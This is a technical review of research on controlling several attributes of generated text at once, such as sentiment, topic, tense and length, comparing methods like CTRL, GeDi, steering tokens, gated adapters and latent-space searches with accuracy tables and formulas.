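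For the test with half of the combinations missing, Zhong and colleagues chose which half to withhold by looking at pairs of values, such as "positive" with "past tense". Let pᵢ be the share of pair i among all pairs in the training combinations, and qᵢ its share among the withheld ones. The similarity of the two halves is:

S = Σᵢ pᵢ^α × qᵢ^(1−α)

Here α is a setting between 0 and 1. S is 1 if both halves contain the same pairs equally often and 0 if they have no pair in common. A program searched for the divisions with the lowest similarity, so that the withheld combinations would contain as many pairs as possible that were rare or absent in training.

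The table shows per-attribute accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for combinations included in training and the second is for withheld ones.

| Method | One missing | Half missing | As many missing as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes (CTRL) | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
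| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Distributional Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| Prior CTG | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
| Llama 2, five examples | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

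All the methods were less accurate on withheld combinations. A system that ignored the requested attributes would average about 41% on these datasets, so FUDGE and Llama 2 retained almost no control over the withheld combinations. PPLM's accuracy hardly fell, but only because it was already close to chance.

Control codes (CTRL), contrastive prefixes and DCG, which learn from texts labelled for all the attributes at once, did best. They lost three or four points of accuracy when one combination was missing from training and 12 to 22 when as many as possible were. Their accuracy on the remaining combinations hardly changed, so a general shortage of data cannot explain the losses. CTRL scored 79.1% with every combination in training and 77.9% on the few that remained in the hardest test.

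Distributional Lens and Prior CTG lost far more, between 24 and 29 points, when only one combination was missing. Both methods search for places where the distributions of the requested attributes overlap. If no training text has the requested combination, the overlap may be empty, even though the methods learn each attribute separately.

Llama 2 and ChatGPT received no additional training, only five example texts in the prompt, so a withheld combination was presumably one that appeared in none of the examples. Llama 2's steep fall in accuracy may therefore mean that it imitated the examples instead of following the request.

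Which combinations are withheld matters as much as how many. When Zhong and colleagues split Fyelp's 40 combinations in half at random, CTRL and DCG were almost as accurate on the withheld half as on the other. With the deliberately difficult split, CTRL lost 5.7% of its accuracy and DCG lost 2.0%. A random half still contains most pairs of values, so these models could apparently handle a new combination of four values if they had seen those values in pairs. They had more difficulty when the pairs were also new.

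### Rehearsing new combinations during training

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models fail because they treat an unseen combination as if it were a similar one from training. A model that has only seen positive sentences about sport in the past tense, for instance, may use the past tense even when the request is for the present. Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the model practise recombining attributes while it is still learning. Each round of training has three steps:

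1. The program takes a batch of texts, such as positive texts about sport in the past tense and negative texts about films in the present. It calculates how this batch would change the controller's parameters θ, and stores the changed version as a trial copy.
2. It tests the trial copy on a second batch that recombines the same values, such as positive texts about films in the past tense and negative texts about sport in the present.
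3. It goes back to the original parameters and updates them to do well on both batches.

With L as the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), η as the size of the trial update and λ as the weight of the second batch, the calculation is:

θ₁ = θ − η × ∇L(θ; first batch)

Total loss = L(θ; first batch) + λ × L(θ₁; second batch)

The second term is large if learning from the first batch makes the model worse at recombinations, so minimising the total favours changes that also work for combinations outside that batch.

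Meta-MCTG improved accuracy on withheld combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.9 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.6 points, for CTRL on the Yelp reviews with half of the combinations missing, where it closed about a third of the gap. The method also needs training data in which attribute values occur in more than one combination. It can't be used in the hardest test, where accuracy falls most, because there are too few combinations to form a second batch.

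Both studies used older models. MAGIC controls a medium-sized GPT-2, and even the general-purpose models in CompMCTG date from 2022 and 2023. Later models learned from so much text that nobody can list the combinations it lacks, which makes the explanation hard to test on them directly. Researchers can still control what they add to a finished model, so more recent experiments test whether a controller trained on some combinations also works for others.

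### Learning a token for "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train a controller for combining behaviours, separate from the controllers for individual behaviours such as answering in Spanish or using between 10 and 50 words.

The first stage produces one new input token for each behaviour. A language model converts every token it reads into a vector called an embedding. Radevski and colleagues add a token that corresponds to no real word and train only its embedding, leaving the model itself unchanged. The model runs twice on the same question. In the role of teacher it also receives a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and in the role of student it receives the new token instead. Training adjusts the embedding until the student assigns nearly the same probabilities to the words of the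 answer as the teacher does. This is self-distillation, because the same model plays both roles. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical:

L = KL( P(answer | question, instruction) ‖ P(answer | question, token) )

The teacher's instruction varies among ten wordings, so that the token captures the behaviour and not one particular phrase.

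The second stage trains the "and" token. The teacher receives two instructions, for example to answer in Spanish and to use 10 to 50 words. The student receives the question, the Spanish token, the "and" token and the token for 10 to 50 words. Only the embedding of "and" can change. Because it has to work for many pairs of instructions, it cannot store just one behaviour.

It could still pick up traces of the behaviours it trains with. If "and" came to resemble the Spanish token, it might push a request for German towards Spanish. Radevski and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the cosine of the angle between "and" and the embedding of each behaviour b in the training pairs:

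Penalty = Σ_b cos²(and, b)

The penalty is zero if "and" is at right angles to all of them. In one test with Qwen3-4B, "and" started from the embedding of the English word. The penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% and left accuracy on pairs seen in training at 94.2%. When "and" started from zero, accuracy on unseen pairs rose by only two percentage points.

The full experiment had 15 behaviours, covering the answer's language, word count, capitalisation and number of sentences. Eleven of them were used to train "and". The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) each had their own token, but "and" never connected them to anything in training. An unseen combination contains at least one of these four. The table gives joint accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, averaged over every order of the requests.

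| Method | Two behaviours, familiar | Two, unseen | Three, familiar | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens with learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Steering tokens with nothing between them | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
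| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen model. For this comparison, Radevski and colleagues trained one adapter per behaviour, then merged them. Two other methods did much worse. A standard form of steering vector met both requests in 0.5% of unseen pairs. LM-Steer, which transforms the model's last internal vector before it outputs a word, reached 13.4%, although its designers intended it for looser attributes such as sentiment, not exact constraints.

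With three unseen behaviours, the learned "and" token was 26 points more accurate than placing the behaviour tokens side by side and 12 points more accurate than using the ordinary word "and". The learned token also seems to have a meaning of its own, since it isn't close to any word in the model's vocabulary, whereas the Spanish and French tokens each lie closest to the name of their language.

### What "unseen" means in this experiment

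Most of the fall in accuracy from familiar to unseen combinations is not an effect of missing training data. Combinations count as familiar or unseen only according to whether they were used to train "and". Accuracy with instructions still fell from 90.7% to 71.8% for two behaviours, although this method involved no training on either group. Radevski and colleagues attribute that gap to the difficulty of the requests. The merged adapters had no training on combinations either.

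The four withheld behaviours were harder even when requested alone. With instructions, Qwen3-8B succeeded 81.6% of the time on these four and 94.8% on the other eleven. Some of them also clash. For example, German is awkward to combine with title case because it has its own rules for capital letters.

A fairer test of the tokens is to compare their losses with those of the instructions on the same requests. When the requests moved to combinations missing from the tokens' training, the tokens lost 14 points for two behaviours and 24 for three, while the instructions lost 19 and 30.

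For three familiar behaviours, the product rule predicts a joint accuracy of about 85% with either instructions or tokens. The observed figures were 83.7% and 83.1%, so accumulation explains most of the loss from adding a third request in this case. For unseen sets of three, the rule predicts that instructions will succeed 73% of the time if one behaviour comes from the difficult group and 54% if all three do. The observed figure over a mixture of such sets was 54.0%, at the bottom of that range. These calculations are approximate because they use averages over behaviours, but they suggest that the difficult behaviours also interfered with each other.

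Results for other models were less favourable to the tokens alone. On unseen sets of three attributes, tokens did better than instructions in four of seven models and worse in the other three. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 39.5% with tokens and 40.2% with instructions. Using both was more accurate than using instructions alone in all seven models, and raised this Llama's accuracy to 52.9%.

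Radevski and colleagues also tried four behaviours at once with the larger Qwen3-14B, adding a request for an answer in JSON. They had still trained the "and" token only on pairs.

| Method | Three behaviours | Four behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| Steering tokens with learned "and" | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| Steering tokens plus instructions | 78.0 | 67.5 |

The tokens' accuracy went from well above that of instructions to well below it. It also depended heavily on the order of the requests, with a gap of 60 points between the best and worst orders for the average combination. Radevski and colleagues take the result as evidence that "and" has learned a general way of combining behaviours. It did work to some extent with four behaviours, but the loss of 23 points suggests that a token trained on pairs does not dependably combine larger sets.

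A program can check all of these behaviours, and none of them is a style, so it is still unknown whether a learned "and" could hold humour and formality each at its requested level. Radevski and colleagues leave tone and style to future work because measuring them would require people or judge models.

### Adapters that share what they learn

If missing combinations are the problem, a direct solution is to add examples of them. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 71,320 examples written by GPT-4. The examples covered six tasks, including controlling sentiment alone, topic alone, and both together.

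Their controller consists of eight LoRA adapters that work side by side. Each adapter i multiplies its input X by two narrow matrices, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, which contain far fewer numbers than the model's own weights. A small network called a gate receives a label for the task and gives each adapter a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The output of a layer is then:

Output = original layer(X) + s × (w₁XA₁B₁ + … + w₈XA₈B₈)

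The constant s sets the overall strength. Two additional losses shape the model's internal vectors. One pulls the average vectors for different tasks closer together, so that attributes from different tasks can overlap. The other separates the vectors for different values of the same attribute, such as positive and negative, which a text should not combine.

The table shows results for Qwen2-7B in percent. The product column multiplies the accuracies for sentiment and topic requested separately.

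| Training | Sentiment | Topic | Product | Both requested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 91.2 | 78.3 | 62.4 |
| One ordinary adapter | 91.0 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 93.2 | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Eight adapters with a gate | 91.8 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 77.2 |

Before training, the model's accuracy on both attributes together was 16 points below the product of its accuracies on each one separately, so the accumulation of separate errors did not explain the whole drop. The gated adapters halved this shortfall. Part of what remains may be due to the test for both attributes using different prompts from the separate tests. GPT-4, which wrote the training examples, scored 70.2% on requests for both attributes.

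Most of the improvement came from the examples rather than the gate, since a single ordinary adapter gained 11 of the 15 points. The gated version was the most accurate on joint requests for three of the five models. Sharing adapters between tasks helped somewhat. When Zhu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each task instead, joint accuracy was three points lower, at 74.2%.

A modest number of joint examples may be enough. In two further tests, Zhu and colleagues cut the joint examples from 12,678 to 1,000 and also cut the data for two other tasks. Joint accuracy was still between 72% and 74% with all three training methods, about ten points above the untrained model. But a developer would need a new set of examples for every combination of attributes. The gate has a similar limit, because it has labels for only six fixed tasks and none for a request such as sentiment plus length.

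### From small combinations to large ones

Nobody can collect examples of every large combination, so it matters whether training on small ones is enough. In the experiments with "and", Qwen3-14B reached 68.0% accuracy on unseen sets of three after training on pairs alone, compared with 63.9% after training on pairs and threes. For Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result. These findings are encouraging but limited, because the models could already follow three instructions fairly well and the new token only had to activate that ability.

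In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They built a dataset of about 30,000 examples, with an average of 13.4 constraints each. Choosing constraints at random produces sets that no answer can satisfy, so they took existing answers and identified the constraints each one already met, such as its length, format or level of formality. They then added some of these constraints to the original request, had four models write new answers, and kept the best. The whole dataset cost about $175 to make.

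The trained models were tested on the same tasks with 5, 10, 15 or all available constraints. The table shows joint accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| RECAST examples | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| RECAST examples, then reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Training with many constraints raised joint accuracy on lists of ten or more constraints but not on lists of five. The longer lists improved even though the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the share of constraints it met, so an answer that met 12 out of 13 earned almost the full reward. The differences are small. Judging by the scores, each level probably had about 200 prompts, so two percentage points would represent only four answers. Joint accuracy also remained low for much larger models.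 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, met all the constraints 22% of the time with five and 13.5% with the full list.

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the model on at most 5, 10 or 15 constraints. Each did best on tests with about as many constraints as it had been trained on, so what a model learned from short lists did not fully carry over to long ones. The version trained on the complete dataset, which mixes lengths, did well at every level. LingGen's training hides a varying share of the targets, so that model also learns from sets of many sizes.

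The RECAST results are weaker evidence about style than the dataset's contents might suggest. On average, 8.6 of the 13.4 constraints concern matters such as tone and style, which only a judge model can check. With five constraints per prompt, the fully trained Llama met all the judged constraints 83.5% of the time but all the program-checked ones only 21% of the time. Style constraints may be easier to meet, but the judge was GPT-4o, which Harada and colleagues found much too lenient in their own tests. Guo and colleagues report that human reviewers checking the dataset's construction agreed with GPT-4o on about 90% of constraints.

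Training on prompts with more constraints can also improve performance on prompts with fewer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning and varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Their two tests had no more than three constraints per prompt, yet models trained with up to five or six did better than those trained with up to three. This differs from the RECAST result for five constraints, perhaps because Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions and used only constraints that a program can check.

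Models had more trouble with new types of constraint than with new numbers of constraints. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% on a test whose 25 types of constraint had appeared in training, but 44.6% on a test with 58 new types. The new types were also harder to begin with, and some of the skill did carry over, since the model had scored only 25.5% on them before training. *VerIF* (2025) reports a similar partial transfer, in which training on five types of constraint also improved performance on others. However, after the training used by Pyatkin and colleagues, the model tended to prioritize the constraints over the task itself, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

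## Combining controllers that were each trained on one attribute

Texts labelled for a single attribute are easier to find than examples of every combination. For example, film reviews come with ratings, and news articles come with subject categories. Many researchers therefore trained each controller on one attribute and combined them only when generating text. For five attributes with three values each, a developer would need 15 controllers, one for each value, instead of examples of all 243 combinations.

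Combining single-attribute controllers works only if they are compatible despite being trained separately. The two usual methods, multiplying the probabilities of several classifiers and blending several prefixes, both depend on assumptions that often fail.

### Multiplying the probabilities of several classifiers

For a text X and k attributes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(X | a₁, …, aₖ) ∝ P(X) × P(a₁, …, aₖ | X)

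The last term is the probability that X has all k attributes. Estimating it directly would take a classifier trained on texts labelled for all of them. If the attributes are independent given the text, the term splits into one factor per attribute, and separate classifiers are enough:

P(X | a₁, …, aₖ) ∝ P(X) × P(a₁ | X) × … × P(aₖ | X)

This assumption is mild for a finished text. Business news may tend to be negative, but someone who has read a whole article learns little more about its sentiment from being told it is about business. The equation would be exact if the text fully determined every label.

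A language model has to choose the next token before the text is finished, so the systems apply the same recipe to each candidate token:

P(next token | text so far, a₁, …, aₖ) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a₁ | text so far + next token)^w₁ × … × P(aₖ | text so far + next token)^wₖ

Setting every weight w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a larger weight strengthens that attribute. In the earlier hotel example, a weight of 1 made "exemplary" 1.5 times as likely as "awesome". With a weight of 2, the classifier's factor of nine in favour of "exemplary" is applied twice, and the word becomes 13.5 times as likely. But a formality classifier with that much influence can outweigh a humour classifier, so developers have to tune the weights together.

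FUDGE follows the formula most directly, with one classifier for each attribute. GeDi gets its probabilities from a small language model trained on labelled text. Suppose this model gives "superb" a probability of 0.02 in positive text and 0.002 in negative text, and the text so far fits both equally well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text is positive after "superb" is 0.02 / 0.022, or 91%. As Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Palette of Language Models*, GeDi is faster than running a classifier on each candidate because a language model scores its whole vocabulary at once.

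PPLM changes the model's activations instead of multiplying the classifiers' probabilities, but the principle is similar. It adds together the changes that would raise the logarithm of each classifier's probability, and the sum of those logarithms is the logarithm of the product.

### An assumption about unfinished texts

Attributes that are independent given a finished text may be far from independent given its first few words. Suppose an article about a football club has reached a point with four equally likely endings. Two are positive and about sport (the team's good results), and two are negative and about business (the club's debts). The request is for a positive text about business. "Positive" and "business" each have a probability of 0.5, so multiplying them, as the recipe does, gives a 0.25 chance of both, when the true chance is zero.

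The mistake can lead to the wrong word being chosen. Suppose that after another possible next word, 40% of endings would be positive, 40% would be about business and 30% would be both. The recipe scores this word at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is lower than the first option's score, even though the first option cannot lead to an ending with both attributes. Better classifiers would not help, because every separate probability in the example is correct. As the text continues, the classifiers' scores for one attribute will fall, but these systems do not go back and replace earlier words.

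GeDi's results fit this account. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports tests that requested a sentiment, a news topic and an absence of toxicity in the same text. GeDi's accuracy on the business topic was 75.7% both when business was the only request and when the text also had to be negative, but 54.3% when the text had to be positive. Positive business news is relatively rare, so multiplying the separate probabilities would often overstate the chance of getting it. However, a topic classifier trained on mostly negative business news might produce the same pattern by treating cheerful words as evidence against business.

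The balance between controllers can matter even when the attributes don't obviously conflict. In *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used GeDi to generate restaurant reviews with a given sentiment and one of three cuisines. Adding sentiment control reduced GeDi's accuracy on cuisine from 97% to 51%, while its accuracy on sentiment stayed above 99%. With both attributes controlled, its accuracy on cuisine was 93% when the request was for American food, but only 36% for Asian and 25% for Mexican. Ignoring the requested cuisine would give about 33% on average. The sentiment controller seems to have overridden the cuisine controller.

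Even GeDi's high score for sentiment is doubtful. Human raters gave its reviews 1.67 out of 5 for sentiment, the lowest of the three systems they assessed. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the reviews were ambivalent or barely readable, which lowered the human ratings but not the classifier's scores.

### Why the midpoint between two prefixes can fail

The simplest way to join two trained prefixes is to put one after the other. The model's attention then draws on both. Huang and colleagues write the output of one attention step as:

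h = γ × h₀ + α × Δ₁ + β × Δ₂

Here h₀ is what the model would produce without prefixes, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the contributions of the two prefixes. The shares γ, α and β add up to 1, so each prefix has less influence than it would alone. If a prefix receives 40% of the attention on its own, adding an equally strong prefix leaves each with about 29%.

Gu and colleagues identify a problem that stronger prefixes would not solve. A prefix trained on one attribute roughly represents the centre of all texts with that attribute, and blending two prefixes gives a point between their centres. Suppose that, on a map where similar texts lie close together, positive texts lie along a north–south street and texts about sport along an east–west street. Positive texts about sport are at the corner where the streets cross. If most texts on each street are at one end, far from the corner, the point midway between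 the two centres is on neither street.

When Gu and colleagues plotted real texts in two dimensions, the attributes formed lopsided clouds with long, thin tails, and sentiment overlapped with sport only where the points were sparse. These plots can mislead because they reduce vectors of 768 numbers to two. In one plot, positive and negative texts appear to overlap, but they separate when plotted without the other texts.

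Their method, called Distributional Lens in the comparisons above, looks for the street corner directly:

1. An encoder turns each training sentence into a vector, and another network turns the vector into a prefix from which a frozen GPT-2 learns to reproduce the sentence.
2. Training also has to keep different values of an attribute apart and bring the centres of the datasets together. The sentiment examples are film reviews and the topic examples are news articles, so without the second requirement the difference in genre could leave no overlap to find.
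3. For a request such as positive sport, the program selects starting points that are close to examples of every requested attribute.
4. From each point, it finds the K nearest examples of each attribute, averages them, and moves to the weighted mean of those averages. It repeats this step several times and keeps the best result.
5. The network from the first step turns that result into a prefix.

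Setting K to 5,000 tests the midpoint directly, because the search then averages all the examples of each attribute and ends up midway between the centres. Per-attribute accuracy was 75.5% at this setting and 87.4% when K was 200 and everything else was the same. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because 200 was the best of 18 settings and the scores fluctuated at low values of K, from 78.8% at 1 to 85.0% at 3.

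The main test combined two sentiments with four topics, giving eight combinations that all also required non-toxicity, with 1,400 texts per system. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each attribute, first requested alone and then in combination. The single-attribute scores for the intersection search come from the same researchers' follow-up, *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022).

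| Attribute | GeDi | Contrastive prefixes | Intersection search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 93.9 → 91.1 | 88.4 → 69.7 | 98.5 → 85.3 |
| Positive | 70.7 → 61.0 | 90.6 → 79.1 | 77.8 → 88.1 |
| World news | 73.4 → 70.7 | 74.5 → 72.7 | 84.5 → 64.9 |
| Sport | 85.7 → 74.6 | 85.3 → 84.4 | 95.0 → 83.3 |
| Business | 75.7 → 65.0 | 93.5 → 60.5 | 84.5 → 94.2 |
| Science and technology | 98.0 → 85.2 | 93.6 → 90.0 | 94.7 → 96.8 |
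| Non-toxic | 94.9 → 94.2 | 93.8 → 92.7 | 88.7 → 90.7 |

The two older methods lost between 0.7 and 33.0 points. The intersection search did much better on business, but it did not remove the load effect, losing about 20 points on world news and 12 on sport. Gu and colleagues had compared their combined results with the single-attribute scores of an ordinary prefix, which made the loss on world news look half as large.

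### Reshaping the map

The follow-up system, PriorControl, is the one that Lorandi and Belz call Prior CTG. It changes the map so that the midpoint becomes a sensible choice. A normalising flow, which is a learned function F that can run in both directions, moves the vectors so that the texts with each attribute form a round cloud. The clouds follow Gaussian distributions, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. For each vector x with attribute a, training maximises:

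log p(x | a) = log π(F(x) | a) + log |det dF/dx|

The first term on the right is larger when F places x where the cloud for that attribute is dense. The second term corrects for how much F stretches or squeezes the space around x. To combine attributes, PriorControl samples near a weighted average of the cloud centres, runs F backwards to get an ordinary vector, and turns that vector into a prefix.

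If two clouds are round and equally wide, the midpoint between their centers is the best compromise because it maximizes the lower of the two densities. Running F backwards multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, so a point that fits both attributes equally well still does so on the original map.

These properties do not guarantee a good text. The best compromise on the new map may not be the best on the old one. The paper's proof that attributes are preserved when points are mapped back to the old map also counts a point as having an attribute wherever the density is above zero. A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so every point meets that condition, including points that are very unlike any text with the attribute.

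The researchers had to adjust the method by hand, trying up to ten settings for each combination. The weights for sentiment, topic and non-toxicity ended up at 2:1:5 for negative texts about technology and 20:26:0.2 for positive texts about business. They also sampled from a smaller area when combining attributes, which makes control more reliable but the texts less varied. For positive sentiment alone, shrinking the spread to a fifth raised accuracy from 78.7% to 99.0% and lowered the diversity score from 64.9 to 54.9. The smaller sampling area may be why the system's texts were so repetitive when Lorandi and Belz requested two attributes.

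PriorControl's per-attribute accuracy over the eight combinations was 89.9%, or 92.2% with an extra step that moved each sample towards denser regions, compared with 87.4% for the intersection search. Accuracy still fell when attributes were combined. Without the extra step, it dropped from 97.1% to 88.0% on sentiment and from 95.9% to 87.4% on topic. Positive business news was the weakest combination, at 65.6% for sentiment and 72.5% for topic, well below the intersection search's 87.6% and 91.7%. In their re-run, Lorandi and Belz found similar accuracy on sentiment but much lower accuracy on topic.

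### Classifying a whole text before writing it

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *MacLaSa*, go back to multiplying classifier probabilities, but they apply the classifiers to a vector z that represents a whole text. An encoder learns these vectors, again with a requirement that the centres of the datasets lie close together. The classifiers then define an energy, which is low when z has the requested attributes:

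E(z) = −λ₁ × log P(a₁ | z) − … − λₖ × log P(aₖ | z)

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the weighted product of probabilities. Ding and colleagues explicitly assume that the attributes are independent. This is more plausible here than for the first words of an article, because z already contains information about how the text will end.

The search for a suitable z starts with a small generator, which proposes a vector similar to those of real texts. A differential equation solver then moves the vector step by step towards lower energy, and a decoder based on GPT-2 turns the result into text. The search method affected joint accuracy, which was 58% with this procedure, 38% when the search started from random noise instead of the generator's vector, and 27% with another common sampling method.

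The study is useful because it reports joint accuracy, whereas Gu and colleagues averaged accuracy over attributes. Each requested combination paired one of two sentiments with one of four topics, so guessing would again score 12.5%. Mix&Match generates text by repeatedly masking words and replacing them.

| System | Joint accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 18.1 | 25.6 | 40.56 |
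| Mix&Match | 50.2 | 68.7 | 164.60 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 53.0 | 52.6 | 0.59 |
| Intersection search | 49.8 | 12.5 | 0.04 |
| MacLaSa | 59.2 | 28.2 | 0.10 |

The intersection search looks much worse here than in its original test, where the product rule gives a joint accuracy of about 75% from the accuracies that Gu and colleagues reported for each combination. The gap may mean that failures tended to fall in different texts, but it doesn't establish that, because the two studies also used different classifiers and partly different openings. PPLM's score is also far below the 52% that Lorandi and Belz measured, although PPLM had only one topic to control in their test.

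The intersection search has low perplexity partly because its texts are repetitive. One text that had to be negative and about sport begins "The last time was bad. The first time is bad." Human raters scored how well the texts matched the required attributes, giving MacLaSa 3.54 out of 5 and the intersection search 2.67.

MacLaSa loses much of the convenience of separate controllers because all the attributes share one map, so adding a new kind of attribute means retraining the encoder and decoder. The intersection search has the same drawback. When Huang and colleagues extended it from two attributes to three, the retraining took 30 hours, while training one additional controller of their own took about six.

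### Interference that builds up across layers

Huang and colleagues wanted controllers that developers could train separately and still use together. They first looked for the place where ordinary prefixes interfere. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and prefix-tuning adds vectors to every one. The researchers trained one pair of prefixes separately and another pair together, then compared the model's internal vectors H for the same input x:

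Interference ≈ ‖H(x; prefixes trained separately) − H(x; prefixes trained together)‖

On restaurant reviews, this difference grew from layer to layer. It was smaller for prompt-tuning, which adds vectors only to the input. The methods with larger differences also lost more accuracy when controlling two attributes.

The paper also derives a lower bound for a single attention step:

Interference > α × ‖Δ₁‖ + β × ‖Δ₂‖

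The coefficients α and β are between 0 and 1 (and are not the attention shares above), and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are again the contributions of the separately trained prefixes, so stronger prefixes imply a higher minimum. But the derivation assumes that two prefixes trained together change the model by more than the sum of what two separate prefixes do, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The bound also covers only one layer at a time. Measurements show that interference builds up over layers, but the researchers say only that the bound "might accumulate" in the same way. A difference in internal vectors also doesn't necessarily mean worse text, because different vectors can lead to equally good sentences.

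Their remedy, Prompt Gating, adds the trained vectors after the attention step, where they cannot immediately interact, and scales the result:

Output at the controller's positions = σ(G) × (attention output + P)

P contains the trained vectors. G is also trained, and the function σ turns each value in G into a gate value between 0 and 1. A low gate value weakens the controller's signal at that point. Each controller learns its own P and G from texts labelled for one attribute, and a developer combines controllers by placing them side by side.

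The table shows percent accuracy for sentiment and cuisine separately. Tailor is a form of prompt-tuning that stops the separate prompts from attending to each other.

| Method | One attribute | Two attributes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 98.3 | 75.4 | 22.9 |
| Prefix-tuning | 81.6 | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| Intersection search | 88.3 | 72.2 | 16.1 |
| Prompt-tuning | 55.5 | 48.2 | 7.3 |
| Tailor | 83.7 | 74.7 | 9.0 |
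| Prompt Gating | 89.4 | 79.9 | 9.5 |

Prompt-tuning lost the least accuracy, but it started not far above the roughly 42% that guessing would give. Prompt Gating lost about as much as Tailor and was more accurate with both one attribute and two. The gates contributed a good deal to that accuracy. Removing the function that limits them to values between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy with two attributes from 84.8% to 76.5% on sentiment and from 75.0% to 61.0% on cuisine.

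Prompt Gating's advantage over ordinary prefixes grew as Huang and colleagues added tense and then required keywords. Adding the keywords lowered average accuracy on the other three attributes from 41.3% to 29.6% with ordinary prefixes, but only from 67.3% to 66.0% with Prompt Gating. In a translation test with keywords and tense, accuracy with ordinary prefixes fell from 84% when they were used alone to 25% when they were combined, and the translations became useless. With Prompt Gating, accuracy fell only from 87% to 86%. Joint accuracy on the reviews would still be low, because Prompt Gating's accuracies were 75% for sentiment, 63% for cuisine and 60% for tense, and the product rule predicts from these that only 28% of reviews had all three.

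### Using one controller at a time

Another way to avoid blending controllers is to alternate between them. *FreeCtrl* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this without training any controllers. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of fixed vectors, and strengthening one makes certain words more likely. One vector promotes "champion", for example, and another promotes "football". FreeCtrl collects keywords for each attribute, finds the vectors that promote them, and groups those vectors into a control centre for the attribute.

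During generation, FreeCtrl compares the text so far with the keywords for each requested attribute. The attribute that the text matches least gets the highest weight. FreeCtrl activates only that attribute's control centre for the next token and sets the others to zero. Once the text contains enough about sport, for instance, FreeCtrl can switch to positive sentiment.

On the eight combinations that Gu and colleagues used, FreeCtrl's per-attribute accuracy was 93.4%, versus 89.9% for the basic version of PriorControl. But FreeCtrl also discards finished texts that score too low on its own measure of relevance. In tests of topic alone, removing this filter lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 92.1%. A similar loss with several attributes would erase its lead over PriorControl. Having controllers take turns also suits attributes that individual words can express. Formality or politeness has to hold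 throughout a sentence, so its controller cannot easily pause while another chooses a word.

### Combining instructions at the level of probabilities

General-purpose models changed what a controller can be. Instead of training a classifier or prefix, a developer can run the same model several times with a different instruction each time and combine the resulting probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues start from Model Arithmetic, a framework by Dekoninck and colleagues, which can add the logarithms:

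log p(next token) = λ₁ × log p₁ + … + λₙ × log pₙ + constant

Each pᵢ is the token's probability under instruction i, and λᵢ is the strength of that instruction. The sum counts any shared effect more than once. If "be polite" and "be friendly" each make "thank you" four times as likely as it is under the unmodified model, and both are added to that model with strength 1, the combination makes it 16 times as likely. Overlap can also weaken an attribute. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a formal style weakens when a second controller is added for a child's tone, which implies informality.

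Their method, Palette of Language Models, uses a weight that depends on the token. Leaving out a small additional term for the event that an attribute's model does not choose the token, the formula is:

log p(next token) ∝ (s₁ × c₁ × log p₁ + … + sₙ × cₙ × log pₙ + log p₀) / M

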